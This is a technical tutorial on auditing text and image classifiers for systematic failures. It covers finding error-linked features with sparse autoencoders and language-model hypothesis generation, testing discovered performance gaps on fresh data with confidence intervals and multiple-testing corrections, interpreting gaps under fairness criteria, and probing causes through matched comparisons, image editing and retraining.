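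To find features linked to errors, the auditor labels each text 1 if the filter is wrong on it and 0 otherwise, then fits a logistic regression on the features. The loss is the same as for an attribute probe, except that the penalty is $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. Unlike the squared penalty, this one sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The auditor raises $\lambda$ until about 20 features have nonzero coefficients. As with error probes, it's best to fit separate regressions for toxic and non-toxic comments.

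A language model then names each remaining feature. Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept that separated the two groups. They did this three times for each feature. A cheaper model checked each name on 200 other texts, and they kept the name that best matched the feature.

A poor name can waste a good feature. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in error rate between texts with and without the feature, and $S(\hat Z)$ the same difference for texts that do or don't fit its name. Movva and colleagues proved that

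$$S(\hat Z)\;\ge\; S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0]\big)}$$

Suppose the filter is wrong on 40% of texts with a feature and 10% of the rest, so $S(Z)$ is 0.30. If the name's precision and recall are both 0.8 and the feature is absent from 95% of texts, the fraction is about 0.21. The guaranteed difference for the name is then only 0.09, although the actual difference may be larger.

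In tests on news headlines, restaurant reviews and political speeches, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs still predicted the target on held-out data. On the speeches, a model that counted 300 phrases from an earlier study had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting the speaker's party. Adding features from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74.

Those targets did not include a classifier's errors, which are probably harder to explain because an accurate filter makes few of them. Training the autoencoder requires no labels, though, so an auditor can use every available comment for that step and needs labelled ones only for the regression.

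Sparse autoencoders are less useful when the auditor already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than ones trained on the original activations, probably because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses information. An auditor with labelled examples of a dialect should therefore train an ordinary attribute probe and use the autoencoder to look for patterns nobody has suggested.

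Zhang, Wald and colleagues got mixed results on the "disagree" group. A linear classifier reached 83.0% accuracy with sparse features and 81.0% with the original activations, but a small neural network reached 85.8% with the original activations and only 250 labels.

Later methods refine the regression. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for known variables when choosing features. This matters if, say, swearing leads to errors in comments about politics but not sport. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds statistical tests for many features at once.

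An auditor with access to the classifier's weights can instead train the autoencoder on the classifier's internal activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer. For each feature, the tool shows example texts and a confusion matrix of the classifier's predictions on the texts that activate that feature.

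### Asking a language model to find the pattern

A simpler option is to paste the misclassified comments into a chatbot and ask what they have in common. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with two methods that do this more carefully. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and has it propose and revise hypotheses. NLParam trains a small neural network on the embeddings and has a language model name its neurons. They also compared HypotheSAEs with BERTopic, which clusters embeddings into topics.

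| Method | Hypotheses that held up, out of 60 | Time on the speeches | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

The costs are based on January 2025 prices. NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because a language model has to check each hypothesis against thousands of texts. A single prompt with 50 misclassified comments would cost almost nothing. The comparison also put HypoGeniC at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it used a smaller model than the other methods to write its hypotheses. Newer models can process far more text at once, so the gap may be smaller now.

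In a test with five known topics to recover, three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the topics. HypoGeniC also tended to restate the task. For example, one of its best predictors of a low restaurant rating was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The equivalent in a toxicity audit would be the true but unhelpful finding that the filter fails on "comments with ambiguous tone".

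As with descriptions of images, the chatbot needs correctly classified comments of the same class for comparison. The auditor should ask for several hypotheses and put each through a blind check on fresh comments. With that check, an invented pattern does little harm, so a chatbot is worth trying alongside a sparse autoencoder.

### Length, language and copied text

Long texts are harder to audit because a single embedding represents the whole text. If a comment has ten sentences and the embedding is roughly their average, one abusive sentence contributes only a tenth of it. Many embedding models also cut off text beyond a limit, which is 512 tokens for BERT. If the classifier reads the whole comment but the embedding model doesn't, the embedding may leave out the text that caused an error.

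Length alone can also produce a performance gap. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial filters seemed to do better on the longer comments in CivilComments, which averaged 48 words, so it's worth comparing groups of similar length.

Splitting long texts into chunks solves some of these problems but creates others. The toxicity label applies to the whole comment, even though most chunks of a toxic comment may be harmless. All chunks of one comment should stay in the same half of the data and count as one example. The auditor should also split texts the same way the filter does in practice. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and removes a comment when any chunk is flagged, it will remove about 18% of harmless ten-chunk comments, assuming the errors are independent.

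In a multilingual dataset, clusters may follow language, so each language needs its own audit. Performance can differ greatly between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested, in eleven languages, how well five open systems ranked subtle hate above harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail model, had an AUC of 0.87 in English but 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, which is close to guessing. Native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 and 0.92, respectively. PolyGuard was built for a somewhat different task, screening requests to chatbots, and two of the three researchers work for a company that makes competing safety software. Still, an embedding model could have the same weakness, so an auditor should check that it can separate known groups in a language before relying on its clusters.

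Copied text is the easiest problem to overlook. Thirty copies of one misclassified comment form a tight cluster with an accuracy of zero, but they show only one error. Auditors should remove near-duplicates. One way to find them is to read pairs of comments with very high cosine similarity, because two comments that differ only by a "not" can look like duplicates but have opposite meanings. Comments by the same person can cause a milder version of the problem. In one hate-speech dataset, according to Hartmann and colleagues, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier or probe trained on such data may learn that author's style, so all of an author's comments should go on the same side of the split.

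## Testing whether the performance gap is real

A discovered group with low accuracy and a fitting description only suggests a hypothesis. The auditor wants to make a claim about every input that fits the description, but slice discovery methods look for errors, so the examples they return are a biased sample of those inputs.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* illustrates this with a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. Suppose there are 1,000 such images, 100 of them misclassified, and a method returns a group of 100 that contains 80 of the errors. The group looks coherent because every image in it shows zebras with people, but the classifier is right on only 20% of them. An auditor who reported 20% as the classifier's accuracy on all images of zebras with people would understate it by 70 percentage points.

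The 900 images left behind are no better as a test. They contain only 20 errors, so they would suggest an accuracy of 98%. The auditor needs images that the method never searched. Suppose they collect 100 and the classifier gets 88 right. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with that result. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ examples, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

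with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 0.80 to 0.93, which includes the true value of 0.90 and rules out 0.20. The Wilson interval also works for small groups with extreme results. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the simpler formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they select the patients who seemed to benefit most from a drug. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) warns that estimates for such a subgroup are biased upward unless they account for the selection. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) corrects for the selection without new patients. It randomly perturbs the estimates for all the candidate subgroups together and subtracts the inflation that comes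 from choosing the subgroup that looks best. Such corrections need a selection rule that a computer can repeat. Fresh data are safer for an audit in which a person looks at images and thinks of a description, because it has no such rule.

### Groups formed from the classifier's predictions

Fresh data don't help if the classifier's predictions decide which examples belong to a group, as they partly do in Domino. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The classifier marks 320 patients positive, and half of them are healthy. Now take 100 of those 320 at random:

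| | All patients | Random 100 with a positive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 80% | about 50% |

These 100 patients share only a positive prediction. Sensitivity is 1 because every sick patient in the group is predicted positive, and specificity is 0 because every healthy patient is too. Any new set of patients selected the same way would give the same figures, which would easily pass a significance test.

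Real groups can come close to this extreme. Bissoto and colleagues grouped test X-rays partly by the classifier's predicted probabilities, and one group had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Grouping by predicted probability affects AUC less directly. A group that contains only high-scoring images has a narrow range of scores, which usually makes it harder to rank sick patients above healthy ones.

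The auditor can use the predictions to find a group, then ignore them when deciding which test examples belong to it. With Domino, this means fitting the slices with the predictions but setting $\gamma$ to 0 when assigning test examples, so that membership depends only on the embedding. The auditor can also assign examples using a written description of the group, as long as it describes the input.

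Another option is to compare the group with other examples that received the same prediction. In the table above, half of all positive predictions are right, so a group of positive predictions that is 48% accurate is unremarkable, but one that is 20% accurate is worth investigating.

### How often people reach the right conclusion

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people form correct beliefs about a classifier by looking at discovered groups. They trained a standard network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of misclassified images as a baseline.

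The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each saw 12 of the 60 groups, 20 images at a time, without knowing which method had produced each group. For each group, they described one kind of image on which the network seemed to do badly, and marked the images that matched. Three people saw each group, so there were 180 descriptions.

The team then looked for photographs that matched each description. For 136 of the descriptions, they found at least 15 photographs. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object.

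| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Average number of matching images, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The share of correct descriptions differed significantly only between Domino and random errors. Groups from both Domino and PlaneSpot had significantly more matching images than random errors did, and participants found them easier to describe. But about half of the participants' descriptions of PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

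A group's coherence did not predict whether its description was correct. Across the groups from the two methods, the correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the performance gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. With only about 85 descriptions, a modest correlation of up to about 0.3 is still possible. But the zebra example shows why the link could be weak. A method can group the errors from a coherent set of images even when the classifier does well on that set overall.

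The three viewers also disagreed about what they saw. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%. It therefore makes sense to have several people describe each group and to test every distinct description.

The verdicts on single descriptions are rough. If the network is 70% accurate on some kind of image, accuracy measured on 15 photographs has a margin of error of about 23 points, more than the 20-point threshold. The photographs also seem to have come from the same test set that the methods had searched, so the errors the methods selected may have made some gaps look larger. The averages are more reliable than any single verdict, but they come from one network and five kinds of object.

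### Fixing the claim before testing it

A fair test has to leave the auditor little room to adjust the claim after seeing the results:

1. Write down the description, with rules for borderline cases.
2. Choose the performance measure, the comparison set and the smallest gap that would matter.
3. Gather matching examples and comparison examples that the discovery method has not searched.
4. Have people decide which examples match, without seeing the classifier's predictions.
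5. Compute the gap and its confidence interval.
6. Correct for the number of descriptions tested.
7. Look for counterexamples.

The rules for borderline cases can be short. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth, so a person just standing next to a giraffe did not count. They also told participants to use descriptions that another person could apply, such as "tennis rackets designed for children", instead of vague ones such as "small tennis rackets". Labelling has to be blind because someone who knows that the classifier failed on a borderline image may be more inclined to count it as a match.

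The comparison set affects the size of the gap. Johnson and colleagues defined the gap relative to the whole class, while Eyuboglu and colleagues defined it relative to the examples outside the group. If the group makes up a share $s$ of the class, then

$$\text{gap from the whole class} = (1-s) \times \text{gap from the rest of the class}$$

A group's performance gap from the rest of the class is nearly equal to its gap from the whole class if the group makes up 5% of the class. But if the group makes up half the class, a 20-point gap from the rest is only a 10-point gap from the whole class.

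The auditor needs to set a minimum gap because, with enough data, even a difference of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They formed 58 groups by race, gender and age, and tested whether each group's false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also flags groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

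Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 fresh images in a group right and 360 of 400 comparison images. The gap is 20 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{400}} \approx 0.048$$

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 to 29 points. The gap is 4.1 standard errors from zero, so chance alone would almost never produce it. If the auditor had set a minimum gap of 10 points, the observed gap would be only 2.1 standard errors above it, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true gap were no larger than the minimum.)

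Failing to find a gap doesn't show that the classifier is safe on the group. The zebra result, 88 right out of 100, is consistent with an accuracy as low as 80%. To certify a group, the auditor has to show that even the largest plausible gap is below the tolerance. Cherian and Candès use bounds that hold for all groups at once. They resample the data many times with replacement, record the largest rescaled deviation across the groups each time, and set the bounds from those deviations. They use this stricter standard because they consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false alarm.

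### Correcting for many tests

If an auditor tests 25 groups at the usual 5% level and none of them differs from its comparison set, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 25 groups needs a p-value below 0.002. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the stricter threshold can miss real gaps.

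The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. With $m$ tests and a target rate of $\alpha$, the auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

They then flag that group and every group ranked above it. Here is an example with ten groups and a target of 5%:

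| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6–10 | above 0.2 | 0.030–0.050 | No | No |

The third group is above its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the fourth group is below its limit.

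According to *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), the guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Audits may not meet this condition. If the auditor compares each group with all the other examples, extra errors that occur by chance in one group raise the error rate of the comparison set for every other group.

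The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works for any kind of dependence. It divides each limit by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is about 2.9 for ten tests, and would flag only the first group in the table. Bonferroni also works for any kind of dependence and flags two, so it is a reasonable choice for a short list of groups.

The auditor should count every description tested on the fresh data, including those that failed. The auditor should leave out groups that the discovery method considered and rejected, because the fresh data wasn't used to choose among them.

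Testing many groups also exaggerates summaries such as the difference between the best and worst groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a classifier that was 80% accurate on each of 100 groups of 50 people. In such a case, chance alone would put roughly 28 points between the best and worst groups. They recommend reporting the variance between groups after subtracting the part due to sampling:

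$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k - \bar Y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

Here $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy on group $k$, $\bar Y$ is the mean of these accuracies, $\hat\sigma_k$ is the standard error of $Y_k$, and $K$ is the number of groups. In the simulation, both terms average about 0.0032, so the estimate is correctly centred on zero.

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected variance indicated clear differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups. When they applied a version of the correction that also allows for the noise added by resampling, they could no longer rule out that sensitivity was the same across groups.

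### Looking for counterexamples

People who have an explanation in mind tend to look for cases that fit it. Johnson and colleagues note that most tools for checking a description worsen this tendency by retrieving the examples most similar to those that suggested the description. They propose retrieving examples that contradict it instead.

To check the description "birds on water", the auditor should look at birds on water that the classifier gets right and birds elsewhere that it gets wrong. If nearly all the birds it gets right are shown close up and the ones it gets wrong are far away, a better description may be "birds that are small in the picture".

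Yan and colleagues describe a similar process with an engineer who tried VISLIX. The engineer noticed snow in some images, searched for more with a text query, and concluded that the car detector could have trouble with low visibility and with cars covered by snow or branches. This conclusion is more specific than "snow", but it is also a new hypothesis. An auditor who revises a description after seeing the test results needs another set of fresh images to test the revised version.

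If a feature comes in degrees, the auditor can also check whether errors become more common as the feature gets stronger. GH-ESD does this. The rank-correlation version from Zhang and colleagues requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the feature causes the errors.

### Retrieving test images without circular reasoning

If 5% of photographs match a description, a person has to look through about 2,000 to find 100 matches. Auditors can save time by embedding the description with CLIP and checking only the closest photographs. But if they also used CLIP embeddings to find the group, the test is no longer independent of the discovery.

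Suppose a classifier fails on dimly lit birds, and CLIP tends to place dim photographs close to the phrase "birds on water". A clustering method finds a group of dim photographs, many showing water, and someone describes the group as "birds on water". The photographs closest to that phrase are also unusually dim, so the classifier fails on them and the description passes the test. But the classifier may do well on birds on water in daylight. The check that Kim and colleagues ran on their Bias-to-Text keywords has the same weakness.

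Retrieval can also hide a real gap, because CLIP seems to favour clear, typical views. Johnson and colleagues found that their network recognised 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. To offset this, their main analysis compared each set of retrieved matches with another retrieved set, such as those 100 photographs. They also tried two alternatives, which changed how many descriptions counted as correct:

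| How the team found and compared photographs | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description, compared with those closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description, compared with the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name, compared with the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

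Domino came first in all three versions of the test, but each version relied on CLIP, which also supplied Domino's embeddings. PlaneSpot used the network's own activations. Some of Domino's lead may therefore come from using the same model for discovery and testing.

Having people check the retrieved photographs removes false matches but can't recover matches that CLIP ranked too low. In a small trial with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues kept only the photographs that a person had accepted as matches. The network was still 47% accurate on those from one retrieval method and 30% on those from the other.

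The cleanest solution is to label a random sample of fresh data by hand. If the group is too rare for that, the auditor can search with something unrelated to the original embedding, such as metadata, captions written by people, or an embedding model with different training data. They can also sample from every level of similarity instead of only the top. For example, they could sort 10,000 fresh photographs by similarity to the description and label 100 from each of three bands:

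| Similarity to the description | Photographs in the band | Matches among the 100 labelled | Matches the classifier got right | Estimated matches in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 500 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 400 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 300 |
| Lowest | 8,000 | 0 | – | 0 |

The top band alone suggests an accuracy of 90%. Weighting the top two bands by their estimated number of matches gives

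$$\frac{400 \times 0.90 + 300 \times 0.60}{700} \approx 77\%$$

This estimate is still uncertain because the middle band's accuracy is based on only 20 photographs, and the lowest band could contain a couple of hundred matches even though none were found among 100 of its photographs.

### Differences in prevalence

Accuracy can differ between two groups simply because a condition is more common in one of them. Suppose a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on two hospital wards:

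| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The classifier is 13.5 points less accurate on ward B because a larger share of the patients there are sick, and it is worse at recognising sick patients than healthy ones. Its accuracy on sick patients is the same on both wards, as is its accuracy on healthy patients. Its positive predictions are more reliable on ward B.

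This problem is common in slice discovery because embeddings often reflect the condition, so clusters can differ widely in its prevalence. The simplest remedy is to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, provided the groups were formed without using the classifier's predictions.

*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups with an unusual AUC, includes the correction in its significance test. It draws 1,000 random subsets of the validation data with the same size and class balance as the group, then checks how extreme the group's score is compared with the subsets' scores. If 80 of ward B's 200 patients are sick, each subset would also contain 80 sick patients and 120 healthy ones. If the ward's score is low compared with the subsets' scores, prevalence alone can't explain it.

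### From a performance gap to a claim about fairness

Even the best possible classifier can have different sensitivity and specificity in different groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show that this is normal when groups differ in their mix of cases (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025).

Suppose a test sorts patients into low risk, of whom 10% have a disease, and high risk, of whom 60% do. These percentages are the same in two groups of people, but group B has more high-risk patients. With only this test to go on, a classifier is most accurate if it flags every high-risk patient and nobody else:

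| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, all flagged | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No other classifier using the same test could be more accurate on either group. Whether this one is fair depends on the criterion:

- **Demographic parity** requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. It flags 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails.
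- **Equalized odds** requires equal sensitivity and equal specificity. The classifier fails on both.
- **Predictive parity** requires equal positive predictive value. The classifier meets this criterion.
- **Sufficiency** requires that the same risk score mean the same actual risk in every group. This also holds, since 60% of high-risk patients have the disease in both groups.

An auditor who reports that a classifier is unfair should therefore name the fairness criterion and explain why it suits how the classifier will be used. For example, if the main danger is a missed diagnosis, unequal sensitivity matters most. Here, group A has lower sensitivity, although its overall accuracy is higher.

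Pfohl and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether the mix of cases explains a gap. The auditor reweights the whole population to match the group's mix, then compares the classifier's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If half the population were high-risk, as in group B, the classifier would be 75% accurate on the population too, so the mix explains group B's lower accuracy.

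They tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity as an input also improved predictions for nearly all groups.

A classifier can be bad even if the gap disappears after reweighting. In the example above, a classifier that flagged nobody would be 65% accurate on both group B and the reweighted population, but it would miss every case.

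These calculations are also valid only if the data represent the population and the labels are correct. If doctors had missed the disease more often in group B, the classifier could learn to repeat their mistakes, and its errors would count as correct predictions because they matched the test labels. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the observed data can't reveal this kind of bias without outside knowledge of how it arose. For the two groups above, retesting a random sample of the people doctors had recorded as healthy might provide that knowledge.

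## Finding out what causes the failure

A confirmed performance gap shows where a classifier fails, but not why. Suppose a classifier often misidentifies animals in snowy photographs. The snow may be the problem, perhaps because the classifier learned to associate animals with green backgrounds. But many snowy photographs also have dim winter light or show the animal from far away, so the problem could be low light or small objects. The right fix depends on the cause, since adding bright photographs of snow to the training data would do little for a classifier that fails in low light.

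A probe that detects snow accurately can't settle this, because it shows only that the embedding contains information about snow, which the classifier may never use. This can happen even when the probe is trained on the classifier's own activations. Suppose the last layer has two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the classifier's score is $3a_1 + 0a_2$. If $a_2$ is high for snowy photographs and low for others, a probe can detect snow perfectly from $a_2$, but changing $a_2$ would not change any prediction. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) similarly reports that sentence representations contained information about linguistic properties that their main task did not need.

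### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison varies the suspected attribute while holding others fixed. Here is an example with 1,000 photographs:

| | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, low light | 150 | 60% |
| Snow, good light | 50 | 90% |
| No snow, low light | 100 | 60% |
| No snow, good light | 700 | 90% |

The classifier is 67.5% accurate on snowy photographs and about 86% accurate on the rest. But snow makes no difference to accuracy among photographs with the same light. The gap arises because 75% of the snowy photographs have low light, compared with 12.5% of the others.

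Jain and colleagues' classifier did badly on AP chest X-rays. These errors could also come from either the view itself or the illnesses of the patients who need it. To find out which, an auditor could compare AP and PA (back-to-front) images from patients with the same recorded conditions.

Matching only removes differences that someone has recorded, and it uses up data quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 combinations, which would leave about six of the 200 snowy photographs in each. Matching can also hide a real cause. If snow misleads the classifier by making photographs too bright, comparing only equally bright photographs would make snow look harmless.

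### Editing the suspected feature

If no matching image exists, the auditor can make one by editing. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether collapsed-lung classifiers rely on chest drains. The test requires images with a drain but no collapsed lung, and the real test set had only 16. *RadEdit* made 628 more by editing the collapsed lung out of other X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

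It is difficult to remove the lung problem without also removing the drain. The editing model was trained on X-rays where the two usually appear together, and an earlier editing method, LANCE, could erase both. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. The text prompt guides the edit only inside the first mask, which covers the collapsed lung. After each step, the method restores the original content inside the second mask, which covers the drain.

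| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data in which drains usually mean a collapsed lung | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Control, trained on other data and taught to outline drains and collapsed lungs | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The control is needed because editing can leave traces that confuse any classifier. If such traces were the main problem, the control should have failed too, but it lost 12 points while the first classifier lost 75. The 12 points could come from editing traces or from some remaining reliance on drains. The control also guards against misreading a high score on the edited images. None of them shows a collapsed lung, so a classifier that never predicted one would score 100% on them but do badly on the real images.

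In a second test, the team removed signs of COVID-19 from X-rays but kept features that revealed which dataset each X-ray came from, such as the markers for left and right. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases from different sources fell from 99.1% to 5.5%. A control trained on cases from a single source rose from 74.4% to 76.0%.

An auditor can also count how often an edit changes the prediction. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, with planted links of increasing strength between effusion and the X-ray view. Editing only the view changed the prediction for 11% of images when there was no planted link and for 47% when the link was strongest. On real images, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an auditor would have seen little sign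 of the problem in the ordinary test score.

The rise from 11% to 47% is more informative than the 47% alone, because the edits may change more than the intended attribute. When Xing and colleagues evaluated their editor, a separate classifier recovered the original effusion label for only 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 83% after a change of age. Since mismatches also occurred after age changes, some are probably classifier errors, but changing the view may sometimes add or remove signs of effusion. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the image and the attributes being edited.

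### Generating new images

Jain and colleagues' generated images test the failure direction itself. Let $r$ be the embedding of a plain caption such as "a photo of a cat" and $d$ the failure direction, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The image generator receives

$$z = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,d$$

This rotates the caption's embedding a fraction $\alpha$, usually a tenth, of the way towards the failure direction. Jain and colleagues also rotated caption embeddings the opposite way, and the classifier did better on the resulting images than on those generated from plain captions.

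The failure direction therefore captures something that affects predictions on new images, but it can combine several features. For the white cats on grass, either the white fur or the grass could cause the failures. The auditor could separate the two by generating images of white cats and brown cats, with each color shown both on grass and indoors.

Generated images may also be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on images generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass" and found an accuracy of 2%. The grass may not be the only cause, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and the generator drew almost all of its plates empty.

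To fix this, the team used Textual Inversion, which learns a new "word" for a class from its training images while the generator's weights stay frozen. Prompts that contain this word produce objects more like those in the original dataset:

| Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plates matched to ImageNet | 90% |
| Matched plates on grass | 75% |
| Matched plates, empty | 6% |

Grass causes some errors, but empty plates cause far more. The auditor should always include baseline images from the same generator without the suspected feature. The prompt "photo of a plate" also produced empty plates, so the classifier would probably have failed on the baseline too, which would have shown that grass was not the main cause.

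Vendrow and colleagues generated separate pictures for snow, night and different kinds of lighting, as the example of snowy photographs requires. They used CLIP to discard pictures that seemed to lack the right object or setting. This removes failed generations, but it may also remove the pictures that are hardest to recognise, making the classifier look better than it is.

### Retraining

If a shortage of certain examples causes a failure, adding such examples or giving them more weight should help. Jain and colleagues tried this with their age classifier, which they had trained on too few old women and young men. They ran the error probes on the training images, doubled the weight of the images they flagged, and retrained the network. For comparison, they repeated the process with the true labels for age and sex in place of the probes.

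| | Original | Probe's choices weighted | True groups weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old women | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.569 |
| Young men | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| Old men | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.872 |
| Young women | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.896 |
| All images | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.797 |

The probe's choices worked almost as well as the true labels, which is good evidence that the probe had found roughly the right images. This result doesn't show that the classifier relied on sex. The flagged images may share something else, and giving hard examples more weight can help regardless of why they are hard. A useful control would be to give the same extra weight to an equal number of random images from the same classes.

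The gain was also small, with the gap between old men and old women shrinking only from 36 points to 33. But a small gain is weak evidence against a suspected cause. The team had deliberately created the imbalance, yet even weighting the correct groups raised accuracy on old women by less than three points. The network already fitted nearly all of its training images, so giving them extra weight probably changed little.

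Adding new images avoids that problem. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Jain and colleagues added 100 images to each broad class and compared three ways of choosing them:

| Added images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.696 |
| Random | 0.712 |
| Lowest classifier confidence | 0.716 |
| Lowest probe decision value | 0.720 |

The probe's choices also helped the depleted subclasses most. Random images account for two-thirds of the overall gain, so an auditor who tested only the probe's choices would have overestimated the benefit of choosing images with the probe.

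The added images can also be synthetic. On CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class from the captions that best described the failures and retrained the network's last layer. Accuracy on the failing groups rose more than with images generated from plain captions, though overall accuracy fell from 0.791 to 0.778. They chose each group's test images by CLIP similarity to the same caption, so this test has the same risk of circularity as other uses of CLIP retrieval.

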